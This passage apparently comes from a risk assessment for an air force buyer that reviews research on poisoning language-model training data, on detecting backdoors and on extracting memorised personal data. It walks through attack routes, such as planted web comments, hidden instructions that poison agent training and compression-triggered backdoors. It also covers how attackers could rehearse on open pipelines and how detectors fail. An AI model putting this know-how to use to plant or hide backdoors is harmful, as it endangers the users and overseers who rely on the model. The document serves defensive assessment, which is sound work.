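Wikipedia has also become a less promising route. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the 6.5 per cent by Wikipedia's 4.3 per cent share of the data for Ai2's early OLMo models, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 per cent of the data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer OLMo collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*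 (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The same multiplication now gives about 0.004 per cent, although a developer can raise Wikipedia's weight by training on it several times.

Graf and colleagues looked instead at comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages they do not own. They posted nothing on live sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with their own, and ran the results through the published filters for Dolma 3. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is then

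0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues put the likely range between 100,000 and 1 million. Most of those pages would have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only several thousand times, which is ordinary work for a spam network. The same method ruled out online advertisements, because their text never reaches the saved copy of the page.

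This is the closest thing to a measurement of p₁, the probability that planted text reaches the training data. It comes from one open pipeline, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter or looser. The estimate may also be too high because a site's spam protection is not always visible in the saved page. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, while the research behind the figure of 250 used documents more than 20 times as long, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

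### How much poison a model has to see

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison a language model's original training data and then test whether the effects survived the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and made 0.1 per cent of the data malicious. They tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger phrase to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private instructions it had received, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to another or get a chosen fact wrong.

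Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after the models were fine-tuned on good answers and on people's preferences between answers. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts that contained the trigger, and without the trigger the model wrote as well as an unpoisoned one. The attack on harmful requests failed because ordinary safety training overwrote it. Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned data, and it persisted at 0.001 per cent of the data.

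That is 1 million tokens out of 100 billion. Because every model in the experiment was trained on the same amount of text, the results can't establish whether the attack needs a fixed share of the data (one part in 100,000) or a fixed number of tokens (1 million). The distinction matters little for a small dataset, but the two amounts would be very different for a commercial model trained on far more text.

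*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute designed to separate the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, as is done in practice, up to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times from different random starting points, for 72 models in total.

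The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200. When the researchers gave the models the same prompts without the trigger, the output stayed coherent.

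Souly and colleagues repeated the test by resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time poisoning it to switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The model hardly ever switched language in response to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would probably have noticed nothing.

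The 250 documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens in the study's largest dataset. For that dataset and a hypothetical commercial one of 15 trillion tokens, the table compares how much poisoned data an attacker would need if the required number of documents stayed constant and if the required share of the data did.

| What the attack needs | Poisoned tokens in 260 billion | Poisoned tokens in 15 trillion |
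|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, whatever the size | 420,000 (0.00016%) | 420,000 (0.0000028%) |
| 0.001% of the data | 2.6 million | 150 million |
| 0.1% of the data | 260 million | 15 billion |

If the number of poisoned documents required stays constant, the attacker needs about as much text as three novels. If the required share stays at 0.1 per cent of the training data, the attacker needs nearly 9 million documents of the same length, which would be much harder to place and much easier to notice.

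Applying the constant count to a commercial model is an extrapolation. The datasets in the study ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold increase, and 15 trillion tokens is 58 times the largest of them. The smooth result over the tested range is a good reason to expect the count to grow slowly, if at all, but it cannot rule out a change at larger scales. No published experiment has yet tested the count at 15 trillion tokens. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still treated the result as making such attacks more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model. Graf and colleagues also poisoned models' original training data, but their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters.

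General damage to a model seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a share ε of its training data is corrupt. The loss of quality was roughly

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. So the share does matter to someone who wants to make a model worse at everything. An attacker who plants 420,000 tokens among trillions has a tiny ε, and the buyer should expect no visible drop in the model's general test scores.

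Poison can also do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on the usual medical tests. Such an attack is less precise than a backdoor, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject. But the attacker does not need to deliver a trigger, so p₃, the probability that the trigger reaches the model, can be left out of the calculation.

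### Poison added during fine-tuning

An attacker may find it easier to influence the smaller datasets that developers use after the original training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Someone with access to the data, such as a contractor's employee, would have to insert the poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical that is.

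An attacker may not need an insider to poison an AI agent, which browses websites and operates software. Developers often record a strong model carrying out tasks on the web and then fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in the pages that the strong model visited. The strong model followed them, and its recorded actions became training examples for the cheaper model. In one test, 200 of about 4,000 examples were poisoned. The paper also tested supplying poisoned recordings directly and starting from a base model that already had a backdoor. All three methods worked, and a small number of poisoned examples could make an agent leak a user's confidential data more than 80 per cent of the time. Further training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks made it better at them but did not remove the backdoor.

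The agents in these tests had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they could send data to an outside address. The air force's model only returns text to staff on a classified network, so it could not steal data this way. If the air force later connects the model to tools that send messages or change files, it will have to redo the estimate.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding a large amount of clean data made a fine-tuning poison stronger. The researchers told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, in reply to a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy replied in German to 72 per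 cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Their explanation depends on what the model learns to associate with the German. The task (writing numbers) has influence a, and the trigger (the name) has influence b. Every poisoned example contains both, so these examples establish only that a + b = 1, and the model tends to learn from them to associate the German with the task. In the clean examples, the task appears without the trigger or any German, so a must be close to 0. That leaves b close to 1, and the name works as a trigger on any subject.

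The effect also appeared in tests that did not involve numbers or German. When Clarke and colleagues used old-fashioned bird names from a nineteenth-century book as the poison, adding modern bird names raised the share of answers in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1 to 71.9 per cent. In a third test, the poison was examples of a model gaming its tasks, each with an instruction to do so. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when the model was given that instruction.

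These results should worry a buyer who fine-tunes a model on a mixture of its own material and a contractor's. The contractor's examples could look harmless, and even prove harmless in a trial run, but still create a backdoor once the air force adds its own clean examples of the same task. The results do not mean that trillions of clean web pages would strengthen 250 poisoned ones, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on data with a much higher share of poison. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones closely, and unrelated material weakened the effect.

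*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on the software around a model, not on its training data. The attack altered the small program that passes text to and from the model, together with that program's settings file. Each change looked harmless alone, but together they changed what the user saw. The method worked with all kinds of models because it left the model itself unchanged. Even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal such an attack, so the paper is a reason to check the vendor's software but has no bearing on whether web data is safe.

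### Why a real attack would be harder

Most of the planted behaviours were crude. Researchers can easily measure gibberish or a sudden change of language, but users can easily notice them too. An analyst who received gibberish in place of a summary would read the original message and report a fault. The attacker in the intercept case wants the model to write a fluent summary that leaves out one person. Nobody has published a test of that behaviour in a model poisoned through its original training data, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours would need more documents.

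Filtering works best against the attacks that researchers have tested most. Zhang and colleagues expect that filtering out unpredictable text might catch the gibberish documents. Many developers now use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack and another that relied on odd repeated text, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning. An intelligence service would probably write ordinary, fluent sentences, which pass filters more easily.

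Fluent false claims, though, may not survive fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, in 0.1 per cent of the training data. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the comments raised the preference for the chosen company by 18.6 percentage points, which fell to 7.4 after fine-tuning on clean instructions. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. If the remaining effect kept shrinking as models grew, a commercial model would retain almost none of the planted preference.

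Other findings suggest that a planted behaviour can survive later training. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar attack persist in models of up to 7 billion parameters, after more thorough later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the original training text still affected a model's values after later training. Another round of fine-tuning on harmless tasks did not bring back what the later training had suppressed or otherwise change these effects much. That experiment tested broad tendencies, not a hidden trigger. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. A buyer cannot yet give a numerical estimate of p₂, the probability that a planted behaviour survives.

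The attacker must also put the text online before the developer collects its data, when the attacker may not know which armed force will buy the model or what for. The wording has to suit a task the attacker has never seen, and the trigger has to be something the attacker can later include in the model's input. No attacker in these experiments met all of these conditions. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack from planting to use.

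This objection is weaker if the attacker is a patient government. It can plant text for several possible uses at once, because text costs little to produce. It can also rehearse the attack on OLMo's published data and filters, as Graf and colleagues point out. When the vendor releases a new model for public sale, the attacker can type in the trigger and see whether the backdoor works. If it fails, the attacker has lost little and can try again with the next model. The buyer cannot run the same test because it does not know the trigger. Extra fine-tuning for a military version would make these rehearsals less reliable but would not prevent them.

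### What people have found on the real web

The best-documented attempt to influence models in this way is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Few people seem to read them, which led some researchers to suspect that the sites are meant to be collected as text for AI, a practice they call "LLM grooming". DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, the archive from which many developers start when they assemble training data.

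The Pravda network's effect on the models is in dispute. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about the network's false claims and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots different questions and found false claims in only 5 per cent of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8 per cent. The references came mostly in answer to narrow questions that reliable news sites had hardly covered, so Alyukov and colleagues attributed them to a shortage of good sources rather than successful manipulation.

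Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about claims that it already knew the network had spread, which measures how a chatbot handles a targeted lie but gives little indication of how often users encounter one. Neither figure separates the effects of training data from those of web search, since a chatbot that searches the web while answering can cite a Pravda page that was never in its training data. A model on a classified network cannot search the public web, so only what it absorbed in training matters to the air force. The signs of absorption that DFRLab reported are therefore more relevant than either count of citations.

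Pravda is evidence that a state-aligned group will put far more than 250 documents on the web and that some of them reach the archives, which supports a high p₁. It is not evidence of a backdoor, and there is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider planting one in a commercial language model through web data. That absence is mildly reassuring about clumsy attacks but much less so about careful ones, which would stay hidden.

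### The maintenance records and the intercepts

For both uses, the air force should assume that a capable adversary could get text into the vendor's training data. Doing so costs little, and the vendor cannot use its records to rule it out. The two uses differ in what the adversary could then achieve.

To backdoor the model used on the maintenance records, someone would have had to plant public text that taught it a hidden behaviour about aircraft faults and then, perhaps years later, get the trigger into the records. No published experiment comes close to demonstrating that whole sequence. Poison without a trigger is the more realistic danger. Forum posts might, for example, train the model to treat a certain kind of crack as harmless, and its summaries would then play down every such crack. But such an error shows up on ordinary inputs, so the air force can look for it by testing the model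 on old records whose outcomes it knows, and the engineer who reads the originals has a good chance of catching it. The ease of poisoning is not a sufficient reason to reject the model for this work.

The intercepts give the adversary almost everything the experiments assumed, including an easy way to deliver the trigger. They may be in languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues expect an attacker to reach a larger share of the text in such languages, and the figures for some smaller Wikipedias were several times the English figure. Even without a trigger, slanted text could teach the model to treat one group as suspicious and another as harmless, and analysts have no set of known outcomes they could use to check for this bias.

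For the intercepts, it remains unproven that a behaviour as subtle as leaving out one name can be planted with a few hundred documents and survive the vendor's later training (p₂). The air force cannot call this either likely or negligible on the basis of the experiments. For this use, premise A3 is strong enough that the vendor should have to supply evidence against it. The vendor could show how it filters text in the languages concerned and whether it strips out comments. It could also plant harmless backdoors during training and measure how many survive, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Without such evidence, the air force would have to learn what it can from the finished model.

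## Testing a finished model for hidden backdoors

If the vendor has no evidence that its training data is clean, the air force can still test the model, but how much the tests can reveal depends heavily on its access to the model. Someone who holds the weights can examine them and watch the calculations inside the model as it runs. The air force can only send text and read the reply, which rules out most of the methods that have worked best.

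### Four kinds of test

A trigger search works backwards from the misbehaviour. Software looks for text that pushes the model towards the same abnormal output whenever it is added to an ordinary input, so the tester does not have to know the trigger beforehand. With an image model, the software can alter the pixels gradually and keep the changes that bring the abnormal output closer. Words can't change gradually, so some tools for text start from a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary and slowly narrow it down to actual words. At each step, the software uses the model's weights to calculate which change helps most.

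Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. Software calculates statistics from the weights, such as averages and extreme values, and a classifier compares them with those of many models known to be clean or backdoored. A related method records the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise the activations that accompany bad behaviour.

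Testers can also compare the model with a clean reference, such as the version from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a hidden addition is easier to see once the tester subtracts the old weights from the new ones.

Behavioural testing means giving the model inputs and checking its outputs. The inputs may be ordinary tasks or text designed to trigger a backdoor.

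| Test | What the tester needs | Does the air force have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | The weights, or for some tools the probability of each next word | No, unless the vendor provides it |
| Weights and activations | The weights, and usually examples of clean and backdoored models or inputs | No |
| Clean reference | A version that nobody has tampered with, usually with its weights | No, and the vendor may not have one either |
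| Behavioural testing | Permission to send inputs | Yes |

The vendor could run the other tests itself or let an inspector with a security clearance run them. The air force should know how well these tests work before asking for them.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest trial of such tests was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, ranging in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

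In each round, research teams received some models, were told which ones had backdoors, and used them to build a detector. They submitted the detector as software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on models the teams had never seen. The tests ran on machines cut off from the internet, so nobody could inspect the hidden models by hand. NIST scored most of the work by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

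Trigger search did best overall. On images and text, the leading entries mostly scored between 0.91 and 0.96. Weight analysis was faster but less dependable. One method that separated models with a simple linear rule scored 0.99 in a round on image recognition, but no version of it scored above 0.56 in a later round on object detection, where the model designs and datasets were more varied.

Weight analysis also got worse as models grew. A large model doing a simple task has many weights it hardly needs, and a backdoor can use some of them without noticeably changing the weight statistics. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were sensitive to details of how the test team had trained the models. A buyer seldom knows these details, which include the learning rate, or how much each training step changes the weights.

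Detectors also often flagged "natural" backdoors in clean models. These are false shortcuts that a model can learn by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit them just like a planted trigger. An alarm is therefore a reason for a buyer to look closer, but it does not prove sabotage.

In the language-model round of April 2024, the four best teams scored a perfect 1.00. The winning tool, BAIT, searched for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. The backdoors in that round made a model produce a fixed sentence, and a model trained this way tends to complete the sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tried each word in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty. This requires the probabilities of the next words but not the weights. BAIT's developers also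 ran a wider test on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The average AUC was 0.98.

Those results are encouraging for a buyer whose vendor will supply the probabilities, but the perfect score came from only 12 test models. When the testers substituted 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the scores of the same four detectors fell, in the worst case to about chance. An attacker who can send hundreds of messages may be satisfied with a trigger that works only some of the time. BAIT also relies on the backdoor producing a fixed sentence, and a backdoor that leaves one person out of a summary would not do that.

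None of the language-model rounds reproduced the attack that AI Now describes. The test teams added every backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model, because training a language model from scratch cost too much. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion parameters as a gap for future research and describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. They also warn that nobody can be certain that a backdoor is completely gone, so a buyer who finds one may have to discard the model.

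### Detectors built for language models

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that standard safety training could fail to remove a planted backdoor and sometimes taught the model to hide it better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that AI agents, too, can keep a backdoor from their original training text, and that the attack succeeded more often in larger models.

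Detection has improved too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. But a probe flags a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for testing one before purchase. An attacker who knew about the probe might also be able to train a backdoor to evade it.

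The TrojAI teams' own probes were less consistent, averaging 0.998 on backdoors where the bad output came straight after the trigger and 0.865 where it could come anywhere later in the text. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers separated triggered inputs almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but they already knew the triggers, and a buyer would not.

Microsoft has built a scanner that searches models for unknown backdoor triggers. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a practical test must make no assumptions about the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. It gets the model to output fragments of what it has memorised, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. Its published tests covered models of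 up to 14 billion parameters, and it needs access to a model's weights, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

A trigger that is not a fixed string is harder to recover this way. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. They sampled 512 outputs without a prompt, as Microsoft's scanner does, and only one was related to the backdoor.

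How closely a tester has to guess the trigger depends on the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it examined, which would make a search easier. But other words did not set off Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, and an attacker can train a model to ignore phrases similar to the trigger.

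Two recent methods compare a fine-tuned model with a clean one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measured how far each model's weights had moved and flagged any model whose weights had moved in a more unusual way than those of a set of clean models. The first version of the test raised false alarms on two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. Correcting for the size of the change removed both false alarms. The tests used small models, and for one of the three model families the threshold depended on a single clean example.

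*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how an update changed a model's weights and asked it to look for hidden rules. The backdoored updates secretly replaced the site named in a web address with another. Whenever the reviewing model caught a backdoor, it described the replacement correctly. When told that the replacement was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates. A vendor could therefore defeat the review by describing an update falsely.

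Testers who can only query a model have much weaker options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each of a model's replies back to it as the next prompt to try to make it produce its own trigger. The method worked best on Qwen-3, finding 10 triggers in 142 attempts. Sending Qwen-3 the same prompt repeatedly found none.

| Method | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Figures from |
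|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-output backdoors | 36 of 41 models (12% missed) | 0 of 13 clean models | AI News |
| Review of a summary of weight changes | 40 of 47 updates (15% missed) | 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%) | *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* |
| Comparison with clean models, after correction | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models | *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* |
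| Feeding replies back, queries only | 10 triggers in 142 attempts on the best model | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models (0.17%) | *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable, because each group of researchers planted a different kind of backdoor and the last row counts attempts instead of models. False alarms remain a problem for scanners that have no clean model to compare with. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found odd features that it could not connect to any harmful action.

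A buyer could also watch for backdoors while the model is in use. Many systems save time by having a small model draft the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the rejection rate as a warning, since a triggered backdoor makes the large model's output differ from the small model's drafts. In the main tests, at most 0.3 per cent of triggered inputs looked normal. The method can fail if the small model has learned the same backdoor, which is a real possibility when a vendor trains both models on the same web pages.

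### Whether backdoors are undetectable

In several experiments, testers with the weights have caught most of the backdoors, often with few false alarms, and BAIT did so without the weights. The AI Now Institute has described attacks of this kind as undetectable, which is false as a general claim.

The claim is much closer to the truth for a closed commercial model poisoned through the web. The two comparison methods in the table need a version of the model from before the attack. A company that fine-tunes a model for the armed forces has one, so these methods could expose a backdoor that a contractor added during fine-tuning. Poisoned web pages introduce the backdoor during the original training, so no clean version of the finished model has ever existed. The published tests of the other methods used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and mostly backdoors with a fixed trigger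 or output.

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues describe work from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment on a neural network that detects cyberattacks. They found and removed a backdoor by tracing which connections the backdoor used. But the network had only about 10,500 weights, and the method required data that already contained the trigger.

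*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives theoretical support for the stronger claim. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying would reveal. The attacker in the proof is a dishonest developer who controls the whole training process. Someone who posts text on websites has far less control, and nobody has shown that such a person could build this kind of backdoor.

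Premise A4, that no known defence reliably stops these attacks, therefore holds in a narrower form. Nobody has demonstrated a test that would reliably find a web-planted backdoor in a large commercial model, and the air force lacks the access that the most promising tests require. It therefore cannot treat a clean test result as proof that a model has no backdoor, though a vendor who ran these tests might still learn something from them.

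### Testing the version that will run

Developers often compress a model to fit on cheaper or smaller hardware by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can behave well before compression and badly afterwards. In tests of translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, the full models never swapped friend and enemy, but a compressed version did so for up to 85 per cent of the relevant terms.

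The messages were artificial, and the attacker had to supply the model, so the result does not concern web data. The bad behaviour also largely disappeared under some other forms of compression. Dardini and colleagues note that comparing the outputs of the full and compressed versions could reveal the change. Testers should therefore use the exact version that will run on the classified network and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes it. Because the air force cannot inspect the weights, its contract should require the vendor to announce every change.

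### What 30,000 clean tests can show

Behavioural testing is the one method the air force can carry out without help, and its results are easy to misread. Suppose that the model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of passes would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

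The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the air force needs 3/n to equal 0.0001, so it must run about 30,000 tests without a failure. If many of the test records describe the same fault in the same words, the tests are not independent, and the air force needs more of them.

The same reasoning applies to the detectors. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The approximation is slightly off for so few tests, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 21 per cent on the scanner's false-alarm rate. The true rate may be much lower, but 13 tests are too few to establish that.

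Suppose the model has a backdoor triggered by a three-word phrase, and the attacker picked each word from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible phrases. If the air force put a different random phrase into each of its 30,000 tests, its chance of including the right one would be about 1 in 4 billion. Testing with old messages would be no better if the attacker has not yet used the phrase.

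The model would almost certainly pass all 30,000 tests and then fail every time the trigger phrase appeared. The bound would still be correct for inputs like those in the test. Running a million tests would lower the bound to 3 in a million, but the failure rate on the trigger phrase could still be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

### What the assessor can write down

For the maintenance use, the air force can test the model on old records. If it draws 30,000 of them at random and the model misses no recurring fault, the assessor can write, with 95 per cent confidence, that the installed version misses such faults in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar records. This covers poisoning that works without a trigger, such as a learned tendency to underrate a certain kind of crack, provided the sample contains enough cracks of that kind. If only 300 records mention them, the upper bound on the miss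 rate for those cracks is 1 in 100. The assessor should add that the tests do not rule out a trigger that was absent from the records. The acceptable rate is a separate decision, which safety engineers usually base on how bad a failure would be.

For the intercept use, the air force has no old messages with known right answers. It can instead write test messages, in each relevant language, about invented people whom the model ought to suggest, and count how many the model leaves out. If the model leaves out none in 30,000, the assessor can give the same bound, but only for messages like the test ones. The entry for deliberate omission should read "not determined" rather than "low", because the tests had almost no chance of containing the enemy's trigger.

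If the vendor agreed to run a scanner as good as Microsoft's, which misses 12 per cent of backdoors and rarely flags clean models, a result of no backdoors would reduce the odds of one about eightfold. An assessor who had put the chance at 1 in 100 could lower it to roughly 1 in 800. That reduction applies only to the type of backdoor in Microsoft's test, which made a model produce a fixed output after a fixed phrase. No published miss rate exists for a backdoor that quietly drops one name from a fluent summary, so the assessor would have no basis for lowering the estimate for that type.

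## Judging what the personal data in a model gives away

A backdoor needs an attacker who got into the training data. Strand B of the argument does not, because the developer collected the personal data itself, for ordinary commercial reasons. The worry is what people can then do with the model. Khlaaf and colleagues often put several such worries into one sentence, although each needs its own evidence:

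- Personal data in the training set gives a model the ability to watch people or pick targets.
- An adversary can turn a model on public sale against the people in its data.
- An adversary can get out whatever an armed force added by fine-tuning.
- Nobody can take personal data out of a model after training.

There is now good evidence that outsiders can use a public model to identify anonymous people who write a lot online, but much weaker evidence that they could extract secrets from a model they cannot access.

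### What web datasets hold

Premise B1, that companies train models on civilians' personal information, is easy to check when the dataset is public. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from web snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Users had downloaded it more than two million times. The researchers used software to search a random 0.1 per cent of the collection for personal information, both in the captions and in any text inside the images, and checked the hits by hand.

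Researchers found credit cards, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates in the dataset. One image was a military document showing a social security number. An account in that person's name had apparently posted it on social media, but the dataset picked up a copy from another site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the image out.

The search for résumés produced 3,634 images, of which 805 were legible résumés of apparently real people. The researchers matched 168 of those to somebody with a public presence online, usually a LinkedIn profile. Scaling up from that number, they estimated that the whole collection holds between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés that could be matched this way, and the search certainly missed some. Most of the résumés gave contact details, and a few listed the birth dates of the applicant's children.

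CommonPool is for training image models, and Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any commercial product had used it. But text collections also contain personal data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, even though C4's compilers had already filtered it. A buyer can assume B1 holds for any model trained on the open web unless the vendor shows otherwise.

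### What a model memorises

A model cannot necessarily repeat an address that appears in its training data, because most passages have only a slight effect on its weights. Extraction works only on passages the model has memorised, meaning those its weights encode closely enough for it to reproduce. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences they train on. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), memorisation is more likely when a passage is repeated in the data and when the model is larger.

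Khlaaf and colleagues support B3, the claim that adversaries can extract data just by querying a model, with *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). As Hong and colleagues describe the result, an attacker who already had certain captions from the training data could use them to get either of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, to produce a nearly identical copy of the original picture. In the same year, Nasr and colleagues showed that a simple repetitive prompt made ChatGPT print passages of its training text, some of which contained personal information.

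Developers have since added safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by giving each one the opening of a book and asking for the rest. The table shows their best-known case, the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered almost word for word | Did the researchers have to get past a refusal? |
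|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Safeguards on a commercial model therefore do not always stop it from revealing memorised text. But the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. The results may also not carry over to personal data, because a private person's address may appear on the web only once, while a famous novel appears many times.

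In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether Pythia, a family of open models, would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. They gave the models the words that came before each one in the original document. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6 per cent of them exactly, or about 66, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 per cent. An attacker would also need the preceding words, and someone who has those usually has the personal detail already.

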